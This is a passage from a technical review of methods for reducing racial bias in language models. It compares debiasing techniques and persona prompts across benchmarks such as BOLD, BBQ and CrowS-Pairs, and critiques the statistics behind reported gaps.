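Debiasing can also damage a model's other abilities. BBQ tests for this with two kinds of question about the same situations. In one kind, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". In the other, the answer is clear. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in *MASCRDM*.

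| Method | Qwen, no clear answer | Qwen, clear answer | Llama, no clear answer | Llama, clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 76.7 | 41.5 | 52.6 |
| KLAAD | 45.7 | 78.5 | 33.9 | 54.7 |
| Fairness Mediator | 45.0 | 73.9 | 41.6 | 50.0 |
| BiasUnlearn | 52.1 | 73.9 | 56.6 | 41.3 |
| MASCRDM | 51.7 | 74.5 | 52.0 | 50.1 |

BiasUnlearn made Llama-3.1-8B much better at questions without a clear answer, but accuracy on questions with a clear answer fell by 11 percentage points, most likely because the model chose "unknown" more often, even when the passage gave the answer. KLAAD had the opposite effect on Llama. MASCRDM had the best balance on that model, gaining 10 points on one kind of question and losing 2.5 on the other. Its constant checks increased training time by about 56% but memory use by only 2%.

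MASCRDM tested Fairness Mediator with an intervention strength of 4 and 20 adjustment steps. Several bias scores improved substantially, but the continuations of BOLD prompts often stopped making sense. The paper therefore reports results for a milder setting, with a strength of 1, three steps and three layers. Even at this setting, the model sometimes drifted off topic. Asked to continue a sentence about how communist constitutions describe their form of government, it wrote about people wearing something on their left hands to show that they are in mourning.

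Xiao and colleagues had considered strengths from 3 to 9, with 20 steps and at least nine layers. Across nine kinds of bias on LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, they report average reductions of 84% and 80% in BBQ's two bias scores, with no loss of general ability. But they tested both bias and ability with multiple-choice questions, taking the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The model never had to write a sentence, so these tests could not detect incoherent writing. They also provide little evidence about reducing racial bias, because the model's racial bias scores were already 0.70 and 0.07 on a scale from -100 to 100.

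Debiasing can also change the length of the output. *MASCRDM* prints the output for five prompts, and in all five, BiasUnlearn and MASCRDM produced much longer continuations than the undebiased model. Some of MASCRDM's extra text repeats a sentence almost word for word. Because length affects sentiment scores, a model's average score could stay the same while its individual sentences become less positive.

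### Neutral text or equal text

*MASCRDM* ranks methods separately for each group by how close their scores are to zero. By that rule, KLAAD ranks worst on racial sentiment because its text is the most positive. It would still rank worst if all four of its averages were identical at 0.53.

The ranking of methods also depends on the group measured. The paper's main table uses only Asian Americans to represent race, and MASCRDM and Fairness Mediator tie for first there at 0.23. In the full results, BiasUnlearn scores closer to zero than MASCRDM for both African Americans and European Americans. A method can also improve on one of the two targets and get worse on the other. BiasUnlearn's scores are slightly closer to zero on average than the undebiased model's, but its average pairwise gap is slightly larger.

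There is a reasonable case for neutrality. Equality alone would approve of a model that insulted everyone to the same degree, or one that flattered everyone. An encyclopedia should do neither. Neutrality also doesn't require a reference group, so a developer can check it for one group at a time. And perfect neutrality would guarantee equality. For two group averages a and b,

|a - b| ≤ |a| + |b|

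so if every average is within 0.02 of zero, no two groups can be more than 0.04 apart. But the guarantee is worthless at the scores these models get. With averages around 0.20, it only rules out gaps larger than 0.40, about four times the largest gap in the undebiased model.

A more basic problem is that zero is the wrong sentiment score for most texts about people. A fair account would be positive for an athlete's victory and negative for a lynching. In the Qwen test, the undebiased model's writing about fascism scored closest to zero of any topic, at -0.04, while its writing about actresses averaged +0.32. These scores are not good evidence that the model is prejudiced about actresses or fair to fascism.

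A word list gives a score of zero to any sentence without rated words, whether it is balanced, quietly contemptuous or meaningless, so a model can also reach zero by producing empty text. Under the strong Fairness Mediator setting, bias scores improved as the text became incoherent. Kim and colleagues add that a presumed "neutral" standard could remove ways of speaking that are common in some communities, leaving a model that scores better but is less inclusive.

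Their results for gender show how far the two targets can diverge. The table gives average sentiment on BOLD's prompts about actors and actresses. Synthetic debiasing trains a model on counterexamples written by ChatGPT, and FineDeb changes how the model represents words.

| Llama-3.2-3B with | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| KLAAD | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
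| FineDeb | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Synthetic debiasing, targeted | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Synthetic debiasing, general | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

KLAAD produced the most neutral sentiment but hardly changed the gap between the two groups. FineDeb also moved both groups' average sentiment towards zero, but it doubled the gap. General synthetic debiasing almost closed the gap, although it would rank last if the methods were ranked by neutrality. KLAAD had a larger effect on the gap in joy between men and women, which fell from 0.10 to 0.03.

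Equal sentiment across groups is not sufficient either, because text can be equally positive about everyone while having little to do with the people it describes. The model with general synthetic debiasing, for example, described the Black actor Darryl M. Bell as a certified data scientist and ballroom dancer, and had Bernie Sanders thank Plato for his "breakdancing skills". Huang and colleagues' models had a milder form of this problem when their text stopped mentioning the occupation given in the prompt.

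A stronger objection to equality is that different subjects may warrant a different tone. If one group's Wikipedia biographies contain more arrests or wars, a model can equalise the averages only by leaving things out or making things up. This is a serious problem for BOLD's prompts about real people, but much less so for prompts that are identical except for the group. A difference in tone between such matched prompts needs a justification, and for most everyday requests there isn't one. Equal tone on matched prompts is therefore the better target for a racial gap. The tone level is still worth reporting, because a model can treat groups equally by being hostile or bland towards all of them.

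### Another route to equal predictions

One recent method does train on matched prompts and reports results for race. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, use a model's own answers to find group words that it associates with a situation. They then build sets of prompts that are the same except for the group word, and train the model to make similar predictions for all of them. If p₁ to pₙ are the model's next-word probabilities for n prompts and p̄ is their average, the loss is

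L = (1/n) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The loss is zero only when the group word makes no difference to the next word. This is stricter than Huang and colleagues' sentiment version, because it applies to every prediction and not only to tone. It could also remove differences that ought to exist, for example in which holidays or languages the model mentions.

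Lan and colleagues tested racial bias with CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, where a score of 50 is balanced.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs, race | StereoSet, race |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 67.6 → 55.6 | 63.0 → 53.2 |
| GPT-2 | 59.7 → 53.3 | 61.6 → 54.6 |
| BERT | 58.1 → 47.5 | 57.0 → 53.7 |

These are large improvements, but not every debiasing technique achieves them. Counterfactual data augmentation, an older technique that trains a model on text with the group words swapped, moved Llama-2's scores further from 50 on both tests, to 71.4 and 67.2.

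However, a CrowS-Pairs score near 50 shows only that a model prefers the stereotypical sentence about half the time, not how strong its preferences are. Kim and colleagues found that targeted synthetic debiasing improved Llama-3.2-3B's overall score from 65.5 to 55.6, but made its average preference for one sentence over the other about 13 times stronger. The model looked more balanced because strong preferences in opposite directions cancelled out.

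These tests also do not predict changes in sentiment. In the Qwen comparison, BiasUnlearn brought the overall CrowS-Pairs score closest to 50, from 64.5 to 61.7, but did not narrow the racial gap in sentiment. Lan and colleagues' training might do better because its prompts vary the group directly, but their race results measure which words and sentences a model prefers, not the tone of what it writes.

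## Debiasing through instructions and personas

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it or edit its activations, but they can change its instructions. A developer can also adjust the probabilities of the next word before the model picks one. Both approaches take little effort and are easy to reverse, because they leave the weights unchanged. Many companies already give their chatbots configurable personalities, so it would be convenient if a kinder personality also produced fairer text.

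### Self-debiasing

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, used a model's ability to recognise biased text to steer it away from writing such text. They first tested that ability by asking models whether a passage contained, for example, a threat or hateful language about someone's identity. The smallest version of GPT-2 did no better than chance. Answers from GPT-2 XL, the largest version, matched Perspective's labels 72.7% of the time, and those from the largest T5 model matched 87.3%.

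Self-debiasing runs the model twice for every word. The first run uses the ordinary prompt. The second adds an introduction that invites biased text, such as a statement that what follows discriminates against people because of their race. If a word has probability p in the first run and q in the second, its new probability is proportional to

p, if q ≤ p

p · e^(-λ(q - p)), if q > p

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the word "criminal" has a probability of 0.10 after the ordinary prompt and 0.30 after the biased introduction. With λ = 10, the method multiplies 0.10 by e^(-2), which gives about 0.014, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Words that the biased introduction doesn't make more likely keep the same probabilities relative to each other.

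Schick and colleagues give two reasons against the simpler approach of telling the model not to be racist. Language models of the time often handled negation poorly. Also, a text introduced as "not racist" probably has something to do with race, so the instruction could make the model more likely to write about race.

On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the strongest setting reduced the share of GPT-2 XL's continuations that Perspective flagged as identity attacks from 18.2% to 6.5%. For 100 of these prompts, the share of continuations that human raters judged to be identity attacks fell from 19.3% to 9.0%. Race scores on CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is balanced, improved from 64.2 to 52.3 for RoBERTa and by 4 to 6 points for two versions of BERT.

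Scores for sexual orientation got worse in all three models. Schick and colleagues point out that both sentences in a CrowS-Pairs item can be discriminatory. For example, one might call gay men untrustworthy and the other might say the same of straight men. The method penalises hostile words in both sentences, so it doesn't necessarily make the model's preferences more equal.

Self-debiasing could likewise make text more positive overall without narrowing a racial gap in sentiment. It also has to evaluate each word before the rest of the sentence is written, and Schick and colleagues found that it often suppressed harmless words. Suppressing "segregated" in a biography of a civil rights lawyer would probably raise the sentiment score, but it would make the biography worse.

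### The 2023 comparison on BOLD

In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) tested self-debiasing on GPT-2 XL and on BlenderBot 3, a conversational model from Meta with more than 100 times as many parameters. They compared it with two alternatives. One put an instruction before each prompt, after another language model had revised the instruction over ten rounds to reduce bias and toxicity. The other, adversarial triggering, searched for a string of word fragments that made undesirable continuations less likely. Because triggering takes so much computing power, they tried it only on GPT-2 XL.

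For BOLD, they measured toxicity instead of sentiment. They also counted the groups that might have a higher toxicity rate than the dataset as a whole, which were those where the top of the 95% confidence interval was above the overall rate. They report this count as a percentage, and each percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 25 groups across race, gender, religion and politics.

| Model and method | Toxic continuations | Groups flagged, out of 25 |
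|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no debiasing | 0.35% | 18 |
| GPT-2 XL, instruction | 0.64% | 18 |
| GPT-2 XL, self-debiasing | 0.10% | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL, triggering | 0.46% | 17 |
| BlenderBot 3, no debiasing | 0.57% | 18 |
| BlenderBot 3, instruction | 0.40% | 15 |
| BlenderBot 3, self-debiasing | 1.60% | 22 |

Esiobu and colleagues' introduction describes self-debiasing as generally helpful on BOLD but less effective for BlenderBot 3 than for GPT-2. But their table shows that it nearly tripled BlenderBot 3's toxicity and increased the number of flagged groups from 18 to 22. They suggest that the method's standard introductions may not suit BOLD, and warn that toxicity on BOLD is so rare that changes may be smaller than the measurement noise.

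Even the good result for GPT-2 XL may not reflect a smaller difference between groups. A group with no toxic continuations can't be flagged, and a toxicity rate of 0.10% is only about 24 toxic texts in the whole dataset, so some groups could have no longer been flagged simply because the total number of toxic texts fell. Human raters, who read continuations of different prompts, didn't confirm either result. They found stereotypes in 23% of GPT-2 XL's texts both with and without self-debiasing, while the share for BlenderBot 3 fell from 27% to 24%.

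On BlenderBot 3, instructions reduced toxicity and negative regard by 28% on average across all six datasets, more than self-debiasing did. Esiobu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at adjusting their output to an instruction. Chat models have since become far better at following instructions, so a newer test of this approach is more informative.

### Twelve personalities and the racial gap

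*The Illusion of Debiasing*, published in 2026 by three researchers at the University of Chicago, is the most direct test of whether a persona can narrow a gap in sentiment. It uses 12 personas, a high and a low version of each of the six traits in the HEXACO psychological framework: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. For example, the highly agreeable persona forgives people, judges them leniently and controls its temper, while the disagreeable one holds grudges, criticises others' shortcomings and angers easily.

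The researchers gave each persona to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 and again collected about 50 continuations per racial group. The table shows the average pairwise gap in VADER scores.

| Trait | GPT-4o-mini, high / low | Llama-3.1-8B, high / low | DeepSeek-V3.2, high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.152 | 0.119 | 0.066 |
| Honesty-humility | 0.050 / 0.116 | 0.079 / 0.054 | 0.093 / 0.084 |
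| Emotionality | 0.075 / 0.036 | 0.142 / 0.181 | 0.105 / 0.170 |
| Extraversion | 0.073 / 0.080 | 0.111 / 0.136 | 0.126 / 0.106 |
| Agreeableness | 0.037 / 0.212 | 0.054 / 0.197 | 0.089 / 0.117 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.070 / 0.079 | 0.104 / 0.114 | 0.046 / 0.163 |
| Openness | 0.095 / 0.056 | 0.094 / 0.164 | 0.095 / 0.101 |

A high-agreeableness persona reduced GPT-4o-mini's racial gap by three quarters, from 0.152 to 0.037, while a low-agreeableness persona increased it to 0.212. DeepSeek-V3.2's gap rose from 0.066 to 0.170 with a low-emotionality persona, which worries little and is detached from other people.

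To estimate uncertainty, the researchers resampled each group's continuations 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. They tested 144 changes in the gap across race, gender, religion and political ideology, and only a small minority had a 95% interval that excluded zero. For race, they name three reliable changes, all reductions for GPT-4o-mini: high agreeableness (-0.11), high honesty-humility (-0.10) and low openness (-0.10).

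The paper doesn't report GPT-4o-mini's rise to 0.212 as reliable, and its interval (0.111 to 0.327) overlaps heavily with the interval for no persona (0.109 to 0.235). DeepSeek-V3.2 had only one significant change across all four domains, so at least 10 of the 11 increases in its racial gap could be noise. The only reliable change reported for Llama is in the gender gap, which widened from 0.064 to 0.363 with a low-agreeableness persona.

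The intervals are not corrected for multiple comparisons. With 144 tests, about seven intervals would exclude zero by chance even if no persona had any effect.

Personas did, however, change the overall tone a great deal. The groups' averages tended to rise or fall together, and for many traits both the high and the low version made the text more positive than it was with no persona. But for agreeableness, tone more often rose steadily from low to high. The researchers conclude that personas shift the overall level of tone but leave the differences between groups largely unchanged.

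The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is too strong for a sample of this size. With no persona, the interval for DeepSeek-V3.2's racial gap runs from 0.030 to 0.169, so even a persona that doubled or halved the gap could easily have produced no statistically significant change.

### Whether bias moved from race to religion

GPT-4o-mini's religious gap widened under all 12 personas, including the three that reliably narrowed its racial gap. It rose from 0.076 to 0.180 under high emotionality and to 0.165 under high openness, and the researchers report both increases as reliable. High honesty-humility cut the racial gap from 0.152 to 0.050 while the religious gap rose to 0.158, an increase that a test of race alone would have missed.

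The paper's subtitle describes this as redistributing bias. The baseline could account for part of it, because the researchers measured every change from the same set of continuations written with no persona. If that set happened to have an unusually large gap, nearly every persona would appear to narrow it, and the reverse would happen if the gap was unusually small.

The results fit this pattern fairly well. GPT-4o-mini started with the largest racial gap of the three models, and 11 of the 12 personas narrowed it. DeepSeek-V3.2 started with the smallest, and 11 of the 12 widened it. Llama started in between. Seven personas narrowed its gap and five widened it, and the average across all 12 was 0.119, the same as with no persona. For religion, DeepSeek-V3.2 started with the largest gap, which narrowed under 11 personas, and GPT-4o-mini started with the smallest.

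The intervals allow for uncertainty in the starting point, so this objection is weaker for the few reliable changes. But the three reductions in GPT-4o-mini's racial gap all depend on the same 200 starting texts, so they shouldn't count as three independent findings. Collecting a second set of continuations with no persona would be an easy way to check them.

### A second scorer

The researchers also had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rate the tone of 3,900 continuations from -3 to +3, with the source model and persona hidden. They checked whether adding a persona shifted its ratings and VADER's in the same direction.

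| | Same direction, out of 144 comparisons | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in tone level | 75.7% | 0.58 |
| Change in gap | 54.2% | 0.24 |

The two scorers usually agreed about whether a persona made the text more positive. They agreed only slightly more than half the time, close to chance, about whether it widened or narrowed a gap. The researchers therefore treat the check as support for the shifts in tone, but not as a replication of every change in gap.

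The check used only four continuations per group for each persona and model, so one misread sentence can change a group's average considerably, and the gap depends on small differences between these averages. The poor agreement therefore doesn't show that the changes measured on 50 continuations are wrong. However, only VADER supports GPT-4o-mini's reduction under high agreeableness, and its formula compresses high scores.

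### An earlier study that recommends agreeable personas

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same persona descriptions in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, testing GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They were more hopeful, and recommend high agreeableness, among other traits, as a low-cost way to reduce bias and toxicity.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an improvement. For free text, Wang and colleagues summarise each persona's effect with

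score = ½ · [positive share + (1 - negative share) + (1 - toxicity)]

This score rises when the text becomes more positive and has no term for differences between groups.

However, they also give each racial group's shares of positive and negative text, averaged over the three models, so the gaps can be calculated. The first four columns below show the percentage of positive texts.

| Persona | African American | Asian American | European American | Hispanic and Latino American | Gap in positive share | Gap in negative share |
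|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 39.9 | 24.0 | 25.9 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| High agreeableness | 51.8 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 53.7 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Low agreeableness | 32.9 | 27.9 | 19.3 | 24.3 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| High extraversion | 62.0 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 75.4 | 9.6 | 1.5 |
| Low honesty-humility | 88.0 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The two studies agree on the direction of high agreeableness's effect on racial gaps. The average pairwise gap in positive share fell from 8.3 to 5.1 percentage points, and the gap in negative share also fell. But the shares have no confidence intervals. With about 450 texts for most groups, each share could be off by four points or more, so the reduction may be due to chance.

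The narrowing doesn't extend reliably to other kinds of groups. In Wang and colleagues' results, high agreeableness widened the gap in positive share between actors and actresses from 8.0 to 10.6 points. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, high agreeableness narrowed seven of the 12 gaps (one for each of three models in each of four domains) and widened the other five.

The high-extraversion persona more than doubled the overall share of positive text, but the gap in positive share grew slightly, so a more positive tone does not necessarily mean a smaller gap. Similarly, a truth label on false headlines could raise emotion ratings without closing the racial gap. The low-agreeableness persona had its clearest effect on negative text, whose share rose from 8.7% to 34.7% for European Americans and from 2.0% to 18.9% for African Americans. The gap in negative share among the four groups more than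 doubled.

The dishonest persona, which was low in honesty-humility, produced the smallest gap between groups. With this persona, the models wrote flattering text about nearly everyone, and about nine in ten texts were positive for every group, which left little room for a gap. Wang and colleagues advise against using it despite its small gap, because insincere praise could mislead users and erode their trust.

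### Where the two studies conflict

The factual conflict between the two studies is over BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. Both used only its ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is always correct, and the same formula, which gives scores from -100 to 100. But for GPT-4o-mini with no persona, Wang and colleagues found a bias score of 0.8 on physical appearance, while *The Illusion of Debiasing* reports 70.0. On socioeconomic status, the scores were -6.6 and 46.7, respectively.

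No persona was involved, so personality can't explain the 69-point difference. Wang and colleagues used 29,246 questions, while *The Illusion of Debiasing* seems to have used only about 30 per category, since its category scores come in steps of about 3.3. An unlucky selection of questions could explain some of the difference, but the prompt wording or the way of reading the answers probably differed too.

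Race contributes little to this conflict, because GPT-4o-mini's racial bias score was close to zero in both studies and a persona could hardly lower it. There is better evidence that a hostile persona increases bias than that a kind one reduces it. Even in Wang and colleagues' results, high agreeableness did not help every model. Averaged over all categories, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 1.55 to 0.54 but left Llama's at about 1.5. Low agreeableness had a larger and more consistent effect, raising the average to 3.4 for GPT-4o-mini, 6.4 for Llama and 1.9 for Qwen.

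Neither study included BBQ's questions with a clear answer, so neither could tell a fairer persona from one that simply answered "unknown" more often.

### Whether the effect goes deeper than the wording

*The Illusion of Debiasing* includes a word-association test in which the model must assign each word on a list to one of two groups. With no persona, GPT-4o-mini assigned "innocent" and "acquitted" to white and "criminal" and "perpetrator" to black. All three models got the maximum stereotype score of 1 on this list about guilt. Across the study's word lists, the personas rarely changed the scores.

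The researchers take this as evidence that personas change what a model expresses more than what it associates. That is plausible, but the test has no option for words that fit neither group. A model could pick the stereotyped group when forced to choose and still write similar biographies of Black and White people.

Two 2025 studies that the paper cites also cast doubt on debiasing through prompts. According to the paper's summary, Sivakumar and colleagues found that a model's original biases remained strongly correlated with its biases after prompting, and that no prompt-based method consistently prevented them from carrying over. Yang and colleagues found that apparent successes were often superficial and partly due to flawed metrics.

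The lack of any consistently effective method is stronger evidence against prompting than a strong correlation between the biases before and after prompting. An instruction that halved every bias would still leave the two perfectly correlated. The persona experiments were also inconsistent, with the same instruction narrowing a gap in one model and widening it in another. A developer who wants to use a persona to narrow gaps would have to measure them again for each model and each set of groups.

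## When a small difference in averages is more than noise

If a researcher repeated one of the persona experiments with the same model and instructions, the racial gap would come out somewhat different, because the model picks its words partly at random. A new sample of people would change it further. The standard error estimates how much a result typically varies between such repeats. For an average of n independent scores, it is

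s / √n

where s is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a single score from the average. For the difference between two groups' averages, it is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. Over many repeats of a study, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

Neither *BOLD* nor *MASCRDM* gives standard errors or intervals for its racial gaps. The ones below, like all other statistics not credited to a paper, are new calculations from the published counts and averages.

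### The counts behind BOLD's percentages

The standard error for a share p of n texts is √(p(1-p)/n). The toxicity intervals in this table use an exact method that works for very small counts.

| Group | Negative share, 95% interval | Toxic share, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 7.6% to 8.7% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
| European American | 7.2% to 7.8% | 0.15% to 0.25% |
| Hispanic and Latino American | 5.0% to 9.0% | 0.004% to 0.90% |
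| Asian American | 4.3% to 5.5% | 0.02% to 0.20% |

The interval for the Hispanic and Latino negative share includes both the African American and the European American share, so the group's place in the ranking is unknown. Only one of the group's texts was toxic, so its true toxicity rate could be anywhere from almost zero to three times the African American rate.

The African American negative share is 0.67 percentage points above the European American share, with a standard error of 0.30 and an interval of about 0.1 to 1.3. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant by the usual standard. The p-value is about 0.03, which means that if the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur in about 3% of studies.

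That interval is too narrow, though, because the formula treats every text as independent. Each prompt has six texts, which all begin with the same words about the same person. If the opening mentions a murder trial, most of them will probably be negative. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 5r), where r is the correlation between texts from the same prompt. A correlation of only 0.06 would widen the interval enough to include zero, and the real correlation is very likely higher. At 0.2, the interval would run from -0.2 to 1.5.

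Dhamala and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for both sentiment and toxicity, but their test compares all four groups at once, so one unusual group can produce a low value. In the sentiment test, that group is Asian Americans, and without them the p-value rises to about 0.06. For toxicity, the counts give a p-value of about 0.03 even with all four groups included. The published value may come from a finer breakdown, such as one by model.

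The evidence on regard is even weaker. None of the 12 differences between African and European Americans (positive and negative regard in each of six sources) is larger than 1.4 standard errors. Negative regard was higher for African Americans in five of the six sources, but chance alone would produce that result in at least five sources about one time in nine.

CTRL's Reddit styles had larger gaps in anger and disgust than Wikipedia, but of those four gaps, only the one in disgust with the thoughts code (1.40 points) is more than two standard errors from zero. It is 0.85 points larger than Wikipedia's gap, a difference of about 1.1 standard errors assuming the two sets of texts are independent, so CTRL may not have added to the gap at all.

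### A reliable difference can be tiny

A p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the number of texts. To judge size alone, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation of the individual texts' scores, which gives an effect size that doesn't grow with the number of texts.

*MASCRDM* reports no standard deviations, so the next table assumes a standard deviation of 0.4 for sentiment and one independent continuation per BOLD prompt. The 0.4 is probably slightly high, since the intervals for the gap between actors and actresses in *The Illusion of Debiasing* imply about 0.33 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.34 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

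| Qwen texts, compared with European American | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.03 | 0.011 | 2.7 | 0.075 |
| Hispanic and Latino American | 0.04 | 0.040 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Asian American | 0.10 | 0.015 | 6.8 | 0.25 |

The Hispanic and Latino gap is larger than the African American gap but much less certain. The African American gap is probably more than sampling noise, although rounding alone means it could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.7 standard errors.

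The African American gap is also very small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen text about an African American would score higher than a randomly chosen text about a European American 52% of the time. For Asian Americans, the figure would be 57%. With 100 times as many prompts, the African American gap would be 27 standard errors from zero, but the 52% wouldn't change.

Small studies can miss real gaps. With 50 texts per group, the standard error of the difference would be 0.08, so a study would almost always miss a true gap of 0.03. Detecting that gap 80% of the time would take about 2,800 independent texts per group.

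Drawing more continuations from the same prompts improves precision only to a limited extent. If texts from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, ten continuations from each of BOLD's 103 Hispanic and Latino prompts contain about as much information as 280 independent texts. Even an unlimited number of continuations would be equivalent to only about 340, so a more precise result for this group requires prompts about more people.

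### Why the average pairwise gap is never zero

The average pairwise gap also ignores the sign of each difference, so random variation can produce a gap even when the groups don't differ. Suppose a model treats four groups identically, with a true average of 0.30 for each. In a sample of 50 texts per group, the averages might be 0.25, 0.28, 0.33 and 0.36, which gives an average pairwise gap of 0.063. Over many repeated samples, the signed differences would tend to cancel out, but the absolute differences can't.

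For groups of equal size with no true differences, the expected average pairwise gap is

2s / √(πn)

With a standard deviation of 0.4 and 50 texts per group, a model with no racial gap would still show an average difference of about 0.064 from noise alone. *The Illusion of Debiasing* reports almost the same gap, 0.066, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with no persona. DeepSeek's own results imply a slightly smaller standard deviation, which lowers the difference expected from noise to about 0.054, but a gap of 0.066 would still be unremarkable.

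Noise alone would produce a gap above roughly 0.11 about one time in twenty. Llama's gap of 0.119 is barely above that, while GPT-4o-mini's 0.152 is clearly above it. So the evidence for a real gap with no persona is good for GPT-4o-mini, modest for Llama and absent for DeepSeek.

DeepSeek may still have a racial gap. Its gaps under the 12 personas average 0.108, well above the level expected from noise, which suggests a real difference between the groups' texts. The run without a persona may have understated this difference by chance, the personas may have created it, or it may come from the particular people in the sample.

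Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. With BOLD's full set of prompts, a Qwen model with no true gaps would still have an average pairwise gap of about 0.022 from noise alone, compared with the 0.052 calculated from the real model's published averages. About three quarters of that noise would come from the three pairs that include Hispanic and Latino Americans.

### Bootstrap intervals above zero

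The persona study's intervals come from the bootstrap, a method that resamples the texts so that some appear more than once and others are left out. DeepSeek's gap of 0.066 has an interval of 0.030 to 0.169. The interval excludes zero, so the gap appears to be real.

But an interval of this kind will practically always exclude zero, because each resampled gap is an average of absolute differences, which can't be negative and is almost never exactly zero. All 156 intervals for the gap in *The Illusion of Debiasing* are above zero. One of them, for Llama with a high-openness persona, runs from 0.002 to 0.144, although the averages for actors and actresses differ by only 0.003. Resampling also adds more noise to that already in the data. This pushes the resampled gaps upwards, which is why 0.066 is well below the middle of DeepSeek's interval.

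A permutation test avoids this problem. The researcher pools the 200 texts, assigns the four group labels at random and recalculates the gap, then repeats this thousands of times. The shuffled gaps show what noise alone produces, and the real gap is significant if it exceeds at least 95% of them. The researcher can also average the squared differences between groups and subtract the part due to sampling error. This estimate is correct on average, and if it is negative, noise could explain all the differences.

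The paper bases its main conclusions on changes in the gap. A change can be negative, so an interval that excludes zero is informative. Noise inflates the gap before and after the intervention, so its effect on the change mostly cancels out, but only if the scores vary by a similar amount in both cases. With a low-agreeableness persona, the gender interval for Llama implies a standard deviation of about 0.6. At that level, noise alone would produce an average pairwise gap of 0.096 instead of 0.064. A persona can therefore appear to widen a gap by making a model's tone more erratic, or to narrow it by making every text equally cheerful.

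More texts would not fix the disagreement between VADER and the model judge. They agreed on the direction of 78 of the 144 changes in gap, only one standard error above the 72 expected by chance. They agreed on 109 of the 144 changes in tone, about six standard errors above chance. These calculations wrongly treat the comparisons as independent, but the contrast is large. The scorers also agreed less about single texts by DeepSeek (a rank correlation of 0.32) than about those by GPT-4o-mini (0.52), another reason for caution about DeepSeek's gaps.

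### Similar averages with different extremes

In *BOLD*, 0.30% of generated texts about African Americans were toxic, compared with 0.19% of those about European Americans. The difference is only 0.11 percentage points, with an effect size of about 0.02, but texts about African Americans were toxic more than 1.5 times as often.

The extra toxic texts would barely show in average sentiment. If a toxic text scores 0.8 lower in sentiment than an ordinary one, they lower the African American average by less than 0.001. Detecting that shift would take more than three million texts per group, while comparing the toxicity rates directly would take about 36,000.

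*BOLD* had fewer African American texts than that, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.0 to 2.4 even before any correction for shared prompts. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no difference to more than twice the risk. In a check of 152 texts, the toxicity classifier missed about a third of those that people judged toxic, so the true counts could be higher.

Small differences in spread matter most at the extremes. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average, but one group's standard deviation is 10% larger. That group would have about 2.4 times as many texts scoring more than three of the other group's standard deviations below the average, even though comparing the averages would show no difference.

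Two groups can also have similar shares of positive texts but different shares of negative ones. For BOLD's actors and actresses, Dhamala and colleagues found no significant difference in the share of positive texts (17.0% for men and 17.8% for women), but men had a significantly higher share of negative texts (6.9%, compared with 4.7%). A study of hostile text should therefore report each group's share of very negative texts, with its interval, alongside the average.

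### Comparing matched texts

Much of the noise in BOLD comes from differences between people. A study can remove most of it by using the same prompt for every group and changing only the label. For n matched prompts, the standard error of the difference is

s · √(2(1 - r)/n)

where r is the correlation between the two groups' scores on the same prompt. With 500 prompts, a standard deviation of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.75, it is 0.013. Without matching, the study would need 2,000 prompts per group to be as precise.

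AlDahoul and colleagues used this design, showing each headline to all 12 personas. Their 300 false headlines produced up to 3,600 ratings per model and scale, but ratings of the same headline were not independent, so the researchers resampled whole headlines, each with all its ratings. They also did not interpret an estimate when fewer than ten headlines got different ratings from different personas, because those few headlines would have determined the result.

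BOLD's racial groups can't be matched in this way, since each prompt is about a different person. A debiasing study can still match the texts written before and after an intervention, because both start from the same prompts. *MASCRDM* reports only group averages, so readers can't do that analysis. Treating its texts as independent and keeping the assumed standard deviation of 0.4 gives a rough idea of which changes exceed noise.

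- With KLAAD, the African American average went from 0.03 above the European American average to 0.03 below it, a change of nearly four standard errors.
- With BiasUnlearn, the gap between Hispanic and Latino Americans and European Americans grew by 0.04, or 0.7 standard errors.
- With MASCRDM, the gap between Asian and European Americans shrank by 0.02, or about one standard error.

Only KLAAD's reversal looks larger than noise. A matched analysis would probably give smaller standard errors, so the other two changes could turn out to be real.

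### Making many comparisons

Four groups form six pairs. If all four true averages are equal and the groups are the same size, the chance that at least one pair differs significantly is about one in five. A study that compares the four groups on sentiment, three ratings and five emotions has 54 comparisons per model, and on average between two and three of them will be significant by chance.

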